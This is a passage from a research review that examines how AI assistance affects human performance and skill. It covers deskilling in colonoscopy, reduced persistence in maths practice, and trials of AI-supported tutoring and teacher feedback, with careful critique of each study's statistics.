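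The paper recommends stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the evidence for preferring one wording is weak. Of the two groups given a rate, only people who read "20% wrong" made reliably fewer errors than people who read nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Their error rate did not differ reliably from that of people who read "80% correct". After the AI was turned off, any differences among the three groups' error rates could have been due to chance.

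The group that read nothing guessed the AI's error rate most accurately, putting it at 22%, but still copied the AI most. They seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong without working out when it was wrong.

The general warning worked well in the second experiment. In the third, it barely changed what people did while the AI was on, and warned participants still made eight times as many errors as the group without AI. After the AI was removed, their error rate was 15%, compared with 6% for the unassisted group. Vicente and Matute report no significant difference, but that result depends on a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Without it, the p-value would be about 0.04, so the warned group probably kept some of the bias.

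Still, in all three experiments, warned participants copied less than unwarned ones after the AI was off, so the one-sentence warning probably helps. It did not stop people from extending the bias to the half-dark, half-light samples in the first two experiments. A warning can also make people distrust good advice. These experiments could hardly detect that effect, because participants classified nearly all the other samples correctly with or without help. On a harder task, where the AI is usually right and the novice often isn't, too much distrust could leave recipients worse off.

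### Copying an error and losing a skill

Helpers can copy errors from an AI that is wrong, but they can lose skill even if the AI is always right, because it does the work and they stop practising. A supervisor who knows the software's fault can look for that particular mistake in a helper's work. Lost skill doesn't show up as one particular mistake, so a supervisor has to compare the helper's unaided work with how well the helper did before, or with how well others do without the AI.

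Performance can also drop when a tool is taken away, even if people have lost no skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a plan for testing AI fact-checkers, separates the two effects. The "tool-removal cost" is the difference between how well people do with the tool and without it at the same moment. The effect on skill is the difference, at a later test without the tool, between people who practised with it and people who practised another way. Suppose a doctor finds a disease in 30% of patients, then in 38% with an AI, and then in 30% once the AI is gone. The doctor has lost no skill. If the last figure were 25%, the doctor might have lost some skill too.

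A biased AI coach of any kind could teach a mistake, but lost practice is probably a risk mainly with tools that do some of the task. CARE gave feedback after trainees had written their own replies, so they still did the counselling, whereas HAILEY's suggestions could replace part of the writing. Lost practice has long been a problem in aviation. Trattner cites research showing that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose mental skills such as navigation and remembering procedures.

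### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around a suspected growth in the video. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI.

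*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had worked with AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the system.

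Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for an average of nearly 28 years.

A change in attention is a plausible explanation. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may search less actively when the AI is off.

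The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI, and it lists reasons for caution. Exposure to AI was not randomized, each period lasted only three months, and the patients or the season could explain the change. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients were examined, and the reason for an examination also affects how likely a doctor is to find something.

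In remarks published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that detection fell among most of the doctors. One or two careless doctors are therefore unlikely to have caused the result. The researchers also said that detection fell further at centres that had started with higher rates. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

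It is also unclear how much patients lost. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. They may have missed mainly small growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the figures can't rule out a rise or fall of about half.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skill instead of losing it. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this to using a calculator or an autopilot, and consider it harmful only if institutions let unaided ability decline too far. This view is reasonable for a tool that is always available, but the study measured examinations done without the AI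 and doesn't show that those patients benefited from any reallocation of skill.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Separate measurement would be useful to any service that gives helpers live suggestions, but regular practice may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it (648 of 1,382), and detection fell in those examinations. If the AI caused the fall, ordinary work without it did not prevent that. Deliberate practice, in which someone tells the doctor what they missed, might work better.

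Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that many trials measure the benefit of AI by comparing examinations with and without it. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, part of the apparent benefit comes from worse performance in the comparison group.

### No loss in Norway

A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

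| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After the AI was gone, neither group differed reliably from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better, which is what chance would produce.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be a habit that fades once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

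The Norwegian trial is larger, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the true rate after AI could have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%, and a fall to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

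Another problem is that the inexperienced doctors' last phase came, on average, 17 months after their first, and doctors early in their careers would normally improve in that time. Their lack of improvement might mean that the AI had no effect, or that it held back learning that would otherwise have happened, as coaching seems to have done for tumour removal at McGill. The researchers found no clear effect of time itself, but only a comparison with a group that trained without AI over the same months could show which explanation is right.

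Two other colonoscopy studies are reassuring but have the same weakness or a worse one. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at detection kept improving. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned with AI later did better on their own than doctors who learned without it. That study looked back at only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees in one group could account for the difference.

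Together, the colonoscopy studies support a temporary drop in attention more than a lasting loss of ability, but none of them proves either.

### Giving up sooner

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about cause, though on simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants could ask for help from GPT-5, which already had the answers. After 10 or 15 minutes the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

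| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment overstates the harm. Participants were kept only if they solved at least three of the 12 practice problems, which was easy for anyone who could ask the AI. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more people who were weak at math. When the researchers instead chose participants by a test taken before the AI was available, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. A 6-point gap (d = 0.20) is small, but worrying after 15 minutes.

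"Lost skill" is probably the wrong description, since adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. People who asked the AI for answers missed practice that the others got, and they may also have been less willing to try. In each experiment, the gap between the groups in problems skipped was about half the gap in problems solved, so giving up could explain up to half of the harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. People who never struggle alone also don't find out what they can do, which could make them worse at judging their own ability.

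How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done similarly well on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the hint-seekers may have been more determined.

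*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found less harm. The researchers gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Some participants could have an AI reveal where one object belonged in exchange for a small penalty, which was lower for some than for others. In the last phase, when nobody had AI, accuracy was the same whether people had previously had no AI, AI with the lower penalty or AI with the higher penalty. But those who had had AI with the lower penalty took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI.

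The number of times people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, but those who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking improved more. This fits the results for hints and has the same weakness, because keener people may both work longer and learn faster. The penalty also makes this AI unlike most real ones. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did.

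Some experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. Trattner cites a decision-making task in which AI helped people while they used it and did not change how well they later performed without it. In another task, people had to recommend exercises. They did better alone after an AI had contrasted its choice with an alternative than after it had explained only its own choice. The harm therefore depends on what the AI gives people and what they still have to do themselves.

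### Designs that leave the work to the learner

One way to protect practice is to stop the AI from giving answers. Students who used the earlier-described maths tutor that gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable deficit in the later exam. But according to research reviewed in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), such restrictions can make weaker learners lose motivation or become more dependent on the system, and anyone can get round them by opening an ordinary chatbot.

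Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. In their preregistered experiment, 704 people practised fractions. Most had an AI that offered general guidance unless they asked for the solution, and a control group had no AI. Between problems, some of those with the AI saw a message about how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their learning, which also prompted them to consider whether they understood the method. Others earned points for independence: ten for a correct answer with no AI or only general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole solution. Some received both the messages and the points, and some received neither.

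The messages cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half and raised the odds of solving a problem in the later unaided test by about half. The points had no detectable effect on either. People seem to have asked for answers partly because they didn't realise they were learning less that way, and telling them so helped more than rewarding them with points. Because the messages were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence than the comparisons between people who chose hints and people who chose answers.

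A peer support service could easily copy the idea by showing volunteers how often they had sent a suggested reply unchanged and asking what they would have written themselves. This would need its own trial, though, because volunteers have no right answer to check their replies against, as learners do with fractions. Volunteers who write more of their own replies might only be practising their own mistakes.

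## Maths tutors prompted by AI during lessons

Maths tutoring is a good place to find out whether live AI suggestions help recipients, because the tutor can check a suggestion against a right answer and a quiz at the end of the lesson shows whether the pupil can now do the problems. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that suggests replies to tutors while they chat with real pupils. The tutors worked for FEV Tutor, an American company that taught by text chat, and Wang worked there part-time to build the tool into its platform.

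### From teachers' reasoning to suggested replies

When a pupil makes a mistake, inexperienced tutors often give away the answer or just say "try again". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, studied what experienced teachers would do instead. Two maths teachers rewrote tutors' real replies to mistakes. Each week they discussed with a researcher what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Two more teachers then tried out the resulting method, which has three steps:

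1. Judge the error. The pupil may have guessed, slipped up or had nearly the right idea.
2. Choose a strategy, such as asking a question, giving a hint or simplifying the problem.
3. Decide what the strategy is for, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the pupil.

The researchers put these decisions into the prompt before a language model wrote its reply. Other teachers, who did not know who had written each reply, compared the new replies with the tutors' original ones on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4 averaged 0.51 without the decisions, 0.83 with a teacher's decisions and 0.26 with random ones. The teachers' own replies averaged 1.02. GPT-4 did just as well when it made the decisions itself (0.84). Much of the benefit may therefore come from having to make the decisions at all, as long as they suit the pupil.

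In one example, a pupil thought 15 − 6 was 11. The tutor wrote, "That was a good effort." Without the three steps, GPT-4 congratulated the pupil as if the answer were correct. When given a teacher's decisions, it split 15 into 10 and 5, took 6 from the 10 and added the 5 back to get 9. This reply explained the method but also gave away the answer, as the teacher's own reply did.

In the finished tool, the tutor presses a button beside the chat to send GPT-4 the lesson topic and up to ten recent messages, with names removed. The tool then shows three suggested replies, each using a different strategy. The tutor can edit one, ask for a new version or choose from seven other strategies. The tool doesn't send GPT-4 anything from the whiteboard that the tutor and pupil share, so GPT-4 may miss some of the pupil's working.

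### What happened to the pupils

The trial ran from March to May 2024, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils from nine schools in the southern United States. The pupils were in grades 3 to 6 (roughly ages 8 to 12) and had fallen behind. Most came from low-income families. The researchers randomly assigned 388 tutors to get the tool and 395 to work without it. The platform matched each pupil with whichever tutor was free, so a pupil might have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next.

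Each lesson was supposed to end with a short quiz called an exit ticket. Pupils had to pass it without help from their tutor to move on to the next topic.

| Tutors | Sessions with a pass, without the tool | Sessions with a pass, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

This result matters because it concerns the student, who is the recipient here. Most of the counselling and medical trials in earlier sections scored only what the helper did, often using the same AI that had coached the helper. FEV Tutor was using exit tickets before the tool existed, so whether a student passes one does not depend on the AI's criteria for good teaching.

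Part of the gain may come from faster lessons rather than better understanding, because a session counted as a fail if the pupil never reached the quiz. Pupils attempted the quiz in 84% of sessions without the tool and 86% with it. When they attempted it, they passed 73% of the time without the tool and 76% with it, so roughly a third of the 4-point gain comes from more pupils reaching the quiz, though the difference in attempts could be due to chance.

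The gain is also less certain than the headline p-value (below 0.01) suggests. The researchers randomised tutors, but their main analysis treats each tutor-pupil pair as independent, even though a tutor who is good with one pupil is probably good with others. When they allowed for differences between tutors, the estimate was 3.7 points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 6.8, so the tool probably helped, but perhaps only a little.

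The evidence that the AI helped weaker tutors most is less conclusive. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a research review, concludes that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. In this trial, the gain was about 6 points larger for the lowest-rated third of tutors than for the highest-rated third, but that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

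### Having the tool and using it

The 4 points are the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not the tutor used it. Tutors with access pressed the button in about 29% of their sessions, and 149 of the 388 never pressed it. Wang and colleagues also estimated that using the tool had an effect of 14 points.

They could not simply compare sessions in which tutors pressed the button with sessions in which they did not. Tutors probably ask for help when a pupil is struggling, so those sessions would have had worse results anyway. Instead, the researchers relied on the random assignment and attributed the whole benefit of access to the sessions in which tutors used the tool:

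effect of use = effect of access ÷ share of sessions with use = 4 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 14 points

(The full calculation also adjusts for the pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores.)

The 14-point estimate is valid only if access to the tool made no difference in the 71% of sessions where tutors didn't use it, and there are two reasons to doubt that. Tutors with access also had extra training, in which they studied examples of mistakes with AI-written replies and practised in pairs, though Wang and colleagues expect this to have had little effect because all the tutors had already had similar training. Tutors might also have learned a good question from the tool in one session and asked it without the tool in another. The 4-point estimate would then still be right, but the 14-point estimate would be too high, because some of the benefit would have come from sessions where tutors didn't use the tool.

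A tutoring company should plan around the 4 points, because it can't count on tutors to press the button it gives them. Requiring every tutor to press it might not produce 14 points either, since that estimate applies to sessions in which tutors chose to press it.

### Less praise and more questions

The researchers trained classifiers to sort about 241,000 of the tutors' messages by strategy. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and about 10% less likely to offer generic praise such as "That's a good try!"

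These changes are in the right direction but small. Tutors sent about 58 messages in a typical session, and only about 3% of them asked for an explanation, so a 10% increase is about one extra request every six sessions. Generic praise fell by roughly one message every two sessions. These changes seem too small to have raised the pass rate by 4 points on their own, and Wang and colleagues say only that better strategies might explain the gain. Clearer explanations may also have helped, since tutors particularly liked how the tool worded them.

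Pupils' opinions did not differ reliably between the two groups. After sessions, they rated the lesson and the tutor, and said whether they thought the tutor cared about their understanding and whether they felt able to learn maths. The average ratings were already between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 5, which left little room for improvement, and pupils changed tutors too often to form much of a view of any one of them.

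The researchers had originally planned to judge the tool by a standardised maths test at the end of the year. They switched to results from individual sessions because most pupils had very little contact with tutors who had the tool. When they analysed the test anyway, they found no significant effect. They also made a rough estimate of what a full year might do:

- A pupil has about 30 sessions a year, so a gain of 4 percentage points means 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 more quizzes passed.
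- In the previous year's data, each extra quiz passed went with a test score 0.02 standard deviations higher.
- The expected gain is therefore 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.024 standard deviations.

That is about an eighth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect, and Wang and colleagues calculate that confirming it would take about 16,000 pupils. The true effect may be even smaller, because pupils who pass more quizzes may also work harder, so helping a pupil pass one more quiz might not raise the test score by as much. But the AI costs only about $20 per tutor per year, not counting training or the tutors' pay, so even a very small benefit could be worth having.

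### Did the tutors learn?

The trial shows that the tool changed how tutors taught and benefited their pupils, but not that the tutors learned anything lasting. They kept the tool until the trial ended, so the trial didn't test how well they would teach without it afterwards. At the end, tutors who had used the tool were no more confident than the others that they could recognise pupils' mistakes or help fix them, though people can improve without noticing.

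Wang and colleagues leave open whether tutors retain the skill without the tool, as does J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a research network's summary of the trial. FEV Tutor could have found out by switching the tool off for a random half of the tutors who had it and comparing their pupils' quiz results with those of pupils whose tutors had never had it. Instead, it put the tool into all its sessions after the trial, according to J-PAL, and by January 2025 the company was no longer active.

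The tutors' main complaint was that some suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils and needed simplifying. This came from a group discussion with 18 tutors. The company's operations staff and an engineering manager also attended, so the tutors may have held back. The complaint shows they caught some unsuitable suggestions, but the paper doesn't report how many reached pupils. New tutors, who have the most to gain from ready-made explanations, may also be the least able to tell when a nine-year-old won't follow one.

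### When the AI writes the first draft

Tutor CoPilot makes suggestions only when the tutor asks, whereas in a British trial the AI drafted every message and a human tutor decided whether to send it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which used LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, on Eedi's maths platform. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* points out that LearnLM gives the tutor one suggested reply, while Tutor CoPilot gives three. By default, a distracted tutor sends the AI's words when supervising LearnLM but their own when using Tutor CoPilot.

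The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 received a written hint and the other 74 received a tutoring chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, tutored alone and supervised LearnLM on the same days.

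LearnLM's prompt included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception that probably caused it. It instructed the model to guide the pupil with questions, without giving the answer or revealing that it was a bot. Pupils knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but nothing on the screen showed when tutors were using it.

| Pupil's result | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
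|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true figure if the researchers' statistical model is right. Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at helping students correct mistakes, and they were about equally effective.

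The last row attracted the most attention. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points better than a human tutor alone at preparing pupils for the next topic, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the true difference could be zero. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Their analysis adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance but doesn't seem to account for the same pupils appearing many times, which would make the interval too narrow. Eedi nevertheless announced in a press release that tutoring with the AI "outperforms" human-only support. Its later statements are more careful, and *Launched*, its announcement of a second trial, calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

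The trial also had no group that received LearnLM's messages unchecked, so it can't show how much the tutors' supervision contributed.

### Learning from the AI, and missing it

The researchers interviewed five of the 17 tutors, and three said they had learned from LearnLM. One used to try to work out a pupil's misconception herself, but now asked more questions like "what made you think that was the answer?" Another compared reading the drafts to watching a colleague teach and recalled thinking, "I hadn't thought of explaining it that way before."

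The second of these tutors also said she "got to the point of being disappointed" when a session came without AI suggestions. She may have missed being able to help several pupils at once, which was the main reason the tutors valued the AI, without having become worse at teaching alone. The published results don't include a comparison of her unassisted sessions over the seven weeks that would show whether they got better or worse.

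The answer would also affect how to read the 5.5 points. The researchers note that tutors who learned from LearnLM may have taught better in their unassisted sessions, which would make the AI's advantage look smaller than it was. But tutors could also have made less effort in those sessions without drafts to work from, and that would exaggerate the advantage.

Not everything the tutors learned from LearnLM was good. All five complained that it kept asking questions after pupils had understood. One described it trying to "dig a little deeper" into a correct answer when the child just wanted to leave. A tutor who learned from LearnLM to ask more questions, but not when to stop, would have picked up its main fault along with its main strength. These tutors were experienced enough to notice the problem, but a novice might conclude that good tutors always follow a right answer with more questions.

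### What approval shows

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafted messages unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4% when it includes messages in which they edited only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or change an emoji. The researchers treat this as evidence that the AI is reliable. It could also reflect automation bias, because approving a passable draft is easier than writing a better one.

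The approval rate can't separate the two, because it combines the quality of the drafts with the care of the checking:

approval rate = (share of good drafts × chance of approving a good one) + (share of poor drafts × chance of approving a poor one)

If 75% of drafts are good and tutors judge them perfectly, they approve 75%. Tutors also approve 75% if only half the drafts are good and they approve all the good ones and half of the poor ones (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), but then a third of the approved drafts would be poor.

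The second case seems unlikely here. Pupils did at least as well with LearnLM as with a human tutor, which is hard to explain if a third of the messages the tutors approved were bad. Most of the tutors also had more than ten years' teaching experience, and they changed 926 drafts. They most often adjusted the pace (44.3% of the changes), usually so that a pupil who had the answer could move on. Other changes made a message clearer or more accurate (33.6%) or altered its tone (19.5%).

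The trial's error count is weaker evidence of quality. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all LearnLM's drafts. One draft misstated a pupil's answer, and another contained a stray word in Chinese. But tutors found these errors when they reviewed the drafts that they or their colleagues had changed. Apparently nobody rechecked the 2,691 messages that tutors had approved unchanged, so the count leaves out any errors they missed in those messages.

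Even so, factual errors were probably rare. If the tutors caught only one in five, LearnLM would have made 25 errors, or 0.7% of its drafts. One in five is about how often the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right when the AI was wrong. Poor teaching is a bigger concern than factual errors, because a message can be accurate and still confuse or bore a pupil, and a busy tutor could easily approve it.

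Tutors are likely to be busy, since much of the reason for using the AI is to handle more pupils. In a small simulation after the trial, six tutors took on chats until they could no longer cope, while colleagues played the pupils. They managed an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it, or about 41 and 35 sessions an hour. At 41 sessions an hour and about eight drafts per session, a tutor has about 11 seconds per draft to read what the pupil wrote, check the draft and decide whether to change it. Tutors may have had more time in the real trial, but a company that wanted the full saving of about 14% per session would have to leave them less time for checking.

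Three fairly simple tests would show how carefully tutors check:

- Slip some poor drafts in among the real ones, and block any that a tutor approves before they reach a pupil. Some should contain wrong answers and others bad teaching, because tutors may be better at spotting the former.
- Ask other tutors to rate a sample of the approved messages, mixed with messages that human tutors wrote alone, without saying which is which. The platform has stored every message, so this would need no new lessons.
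- Randomly vary how many chats a tutor handles at once. The drafts don't improve because the tutor is busy, so if the approval rate rises with the workload, the tutors are checking less.

It would also help to find out which approved messages help pupils. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a trial at a university where teaching assistants could accept, edit or dismiss AI-written comments on students' work. Students' final drafts tended to be better when their assistants had used more of the AI's constructive criticism, but not when the assistants had used more of its praise. The assistants chose which comments to use, so this doesn't prove that the criticism improved the drafts. Still, it suggests that some kinds of suggestion a helper approves may not help the recipient.

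Eedi's second trial should give better evidence about pupils. It began in April 2026 with 1,525 pupils at ten schools, and a tutor still checks every AI message. According to its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil has the same kind of support throughout and takes an independent standardised test before and after. Eedi planned to publish the results in summer 2026, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December.

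The new trial is less well designed for finding out how the AI affects tutors. Tutors report their experience of each kind of session, but they all rotate among the different kinds from day to day, so there is no group that never works with the AI. If their unassisted teaching changes over the term, nobody will be able to tell whether the change came from using LearnLM's successor or from a term's practice.

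## School teachers given AI coaching and AI assistants

Coaching is one of the most effective ways to improve a school teacher's work, but it costs more than $3,000 per teacher per year, as Hill, Malamut and colleagues note in *AI-enhanced coaching*. Schools are trying two cheaper kinds of AI help. One analyses recordings of lessons and gives teachers feedback meant to change how they teach. The other writes lesson plans, homework and exams, and is not meant to train anyone. Using an assistant of this second kind may still change how teachers teach, and a trial in Turkey measured how teachers' use of one affected their pupils.

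### Better questions in Utah

The American company TeachFX makes an app that lets teachers record their lessons on a phone. The app transcribes each recording and reports, for example, how much the teacher and the pupils talked. In *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues tested an addition to this report that covered "focusing questions", which ask pupils to explain their thinking. "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" is a focusing question, whereas "What is the slope of this line?" steers pupils towards one answer.

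The trial ran from October 2022 to March 2023 with maths and science teachers in Utah. Every teacher received the standard TeachFX report. A randomly chosen group could also see where focusing questions appeared in their transcripts, and received a weekly email with the number they had asked, up to three of their best examples and some ways to begin a new question. Two experienced maths coaches chose the examples from the questions the software had found. The trial therefore measured the effect of this extra feedback, which people helped prepare, and not the effect of TeachFX as a whole.

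The two published versions give different numbers of teachers for the same trial. The first, *Improving Teachers’ Questioning Quality through Automated Feedback*, reports 523, everyone the researchers randomised. Demszky and colleagues' later version in *Computers & Education* reports the 224 whose lessons they analysed. They had planned in advance to exclude people who did not teach maths or science, had no classroom of their own or were recording for a colleague. They also dropped later recordings shorter than ten minutes.

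The exclusions probably didn't create the result. The researchers did the manual sorting without knowing each teacher's group, and the two groups recorded for a similar number of weeks. But the result applies only to teachers who kept recording, some of them encouraged by a raffle for $250 gift cards.

| What the software counted | Without the extra feedback | Change with it | 95% range for the change |
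|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing questions per hour | 22.6 | +4.6 (20%) | +1.2 to +8.0 |
| Times per hour the teacher built on a pupil's idea | 3.8 | +0.3 (7%) | −0.8 to +1.3 |
| Examples of pupils' reasoning per hour | 2.9 | +0.7 (23%) | −0.3 to +1.6 |
| Pupils' share of the talking | 16% | +0.1 points | about −2.3 to +2.5 points |

Only the first change is statistically significant. In a recording of average length (34 minutes), it amounts to two or three more focusing questions.

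### What a gain in one behaviour means

Demszky and colleagues had expected the other three measures to rise too. Before the feedback began, teachers who asked more focusing questions had pupils who reasoned aloud more (a correlation of 0.61). Hill, one of the researchers, told Education Week that they were puzzled when the expected rise did not follow (Banerji, 2023, *Teachers Ask Better Questions With Feedback That’s Frequent, Personal, and AI-Generated*).

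One explanation is that good questions are partly a sign of good teaching, much as gentle pressure was a sign of expertise in the surgical simulator. Teachers who ask them without prompting probably also wait for an answer and use it. A teacher who adds a question because an email praised the last one may accept a one-word reply and move on.

Another possible explanation is that pupils did reason more and the trial missed it. The estimated rise in reasoning is as large, in percentage terms, as the rise in focusing questions, but the true figure could be anything from a 10% fall to a 55% rise. The software transcribed only 41% of what pupils said, so it could not count their reasoning reliably. The result for talking time is firmer, since even the top of its range is only about a minute and a half per hour of talk.

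The gain in focusing questions is also open to some doubt. In tests, the software found 55% of the focusing questions that people had labelled, and about a fifth of the questions it flagged were not focusing questions. Demszky and colleagues argue that such mistakes should not bias the comparison because the feedback was assigned at random, but random assignment makes groups alike only at the start. The examples in the emails all came from questions the software had recognised, so teachers who copied them may have moved towards wording that it detects more easily. If its detection rate rose from 55% to 66%, it would correctly identify 20% more questions even if teachers asked no more of them. A few emails probably wouldn't shift teachers' wording that far, but nobody can rule it out until people score a sample of the lessons.

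Many teachers saw little of the feedback. Between 53% and 65% opened the email in a given week, and no more than a quarter looked at the page in the app. The researchers interviewed seven teachers who had been sent the emails, and most did not know about them. The effect on teachers who read the feedback carefully may therefore be larger than 20%. Among teachers who recorded for at least five weeks, it reached about ten extra questions an hour, though these were presumably the keenest teachers. The emails continued throughout the measurement period, so the trial can't show whether teachers would keep asking the extra questions once the emails stopped. The researchers also had no data on what pupils learned.

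Two earlier online trials of a related tool, M-Powering Teachers, had more encouraging results. The tool gives feedback on how often a teacher builds on what students say. Instructors in an online computer science course did this 13% more often with the feedback, and tutors in a one-to-one research programme did it 10% more often. Demszky and colleagues report that students of the coached instructors also liked their courses more and were more likely to complete assignments. Many of the computer science instructors were volunteers new to teaching, so they had more to learn than most of the Utah teachers. Video calls are also much easier to transcribe than classrooms.

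### An assistant that prepares the lesson

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) reports a trial that gave teachers an AI assistant instead of a coach, in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey in spring 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on the official curriculum. It had ready-made settings for lesson plans, homework and exams, and for teaching problems such as common misconceptions.

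According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, the researchers randomised 85 subject teams in 14 schools, because teachers of the same subject often share materials. Some teams carried on as usual, some got the assistant and an hour's training, and some also got weekly emails about how much they were using it. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils over ten weeks. (Sturgill (2026), in *GenAI Can Make Some Tasks Easier. But At What Cost?*, gives 24 institutions and 4,500 students, perhaps counting participants whom the analysis left out.)

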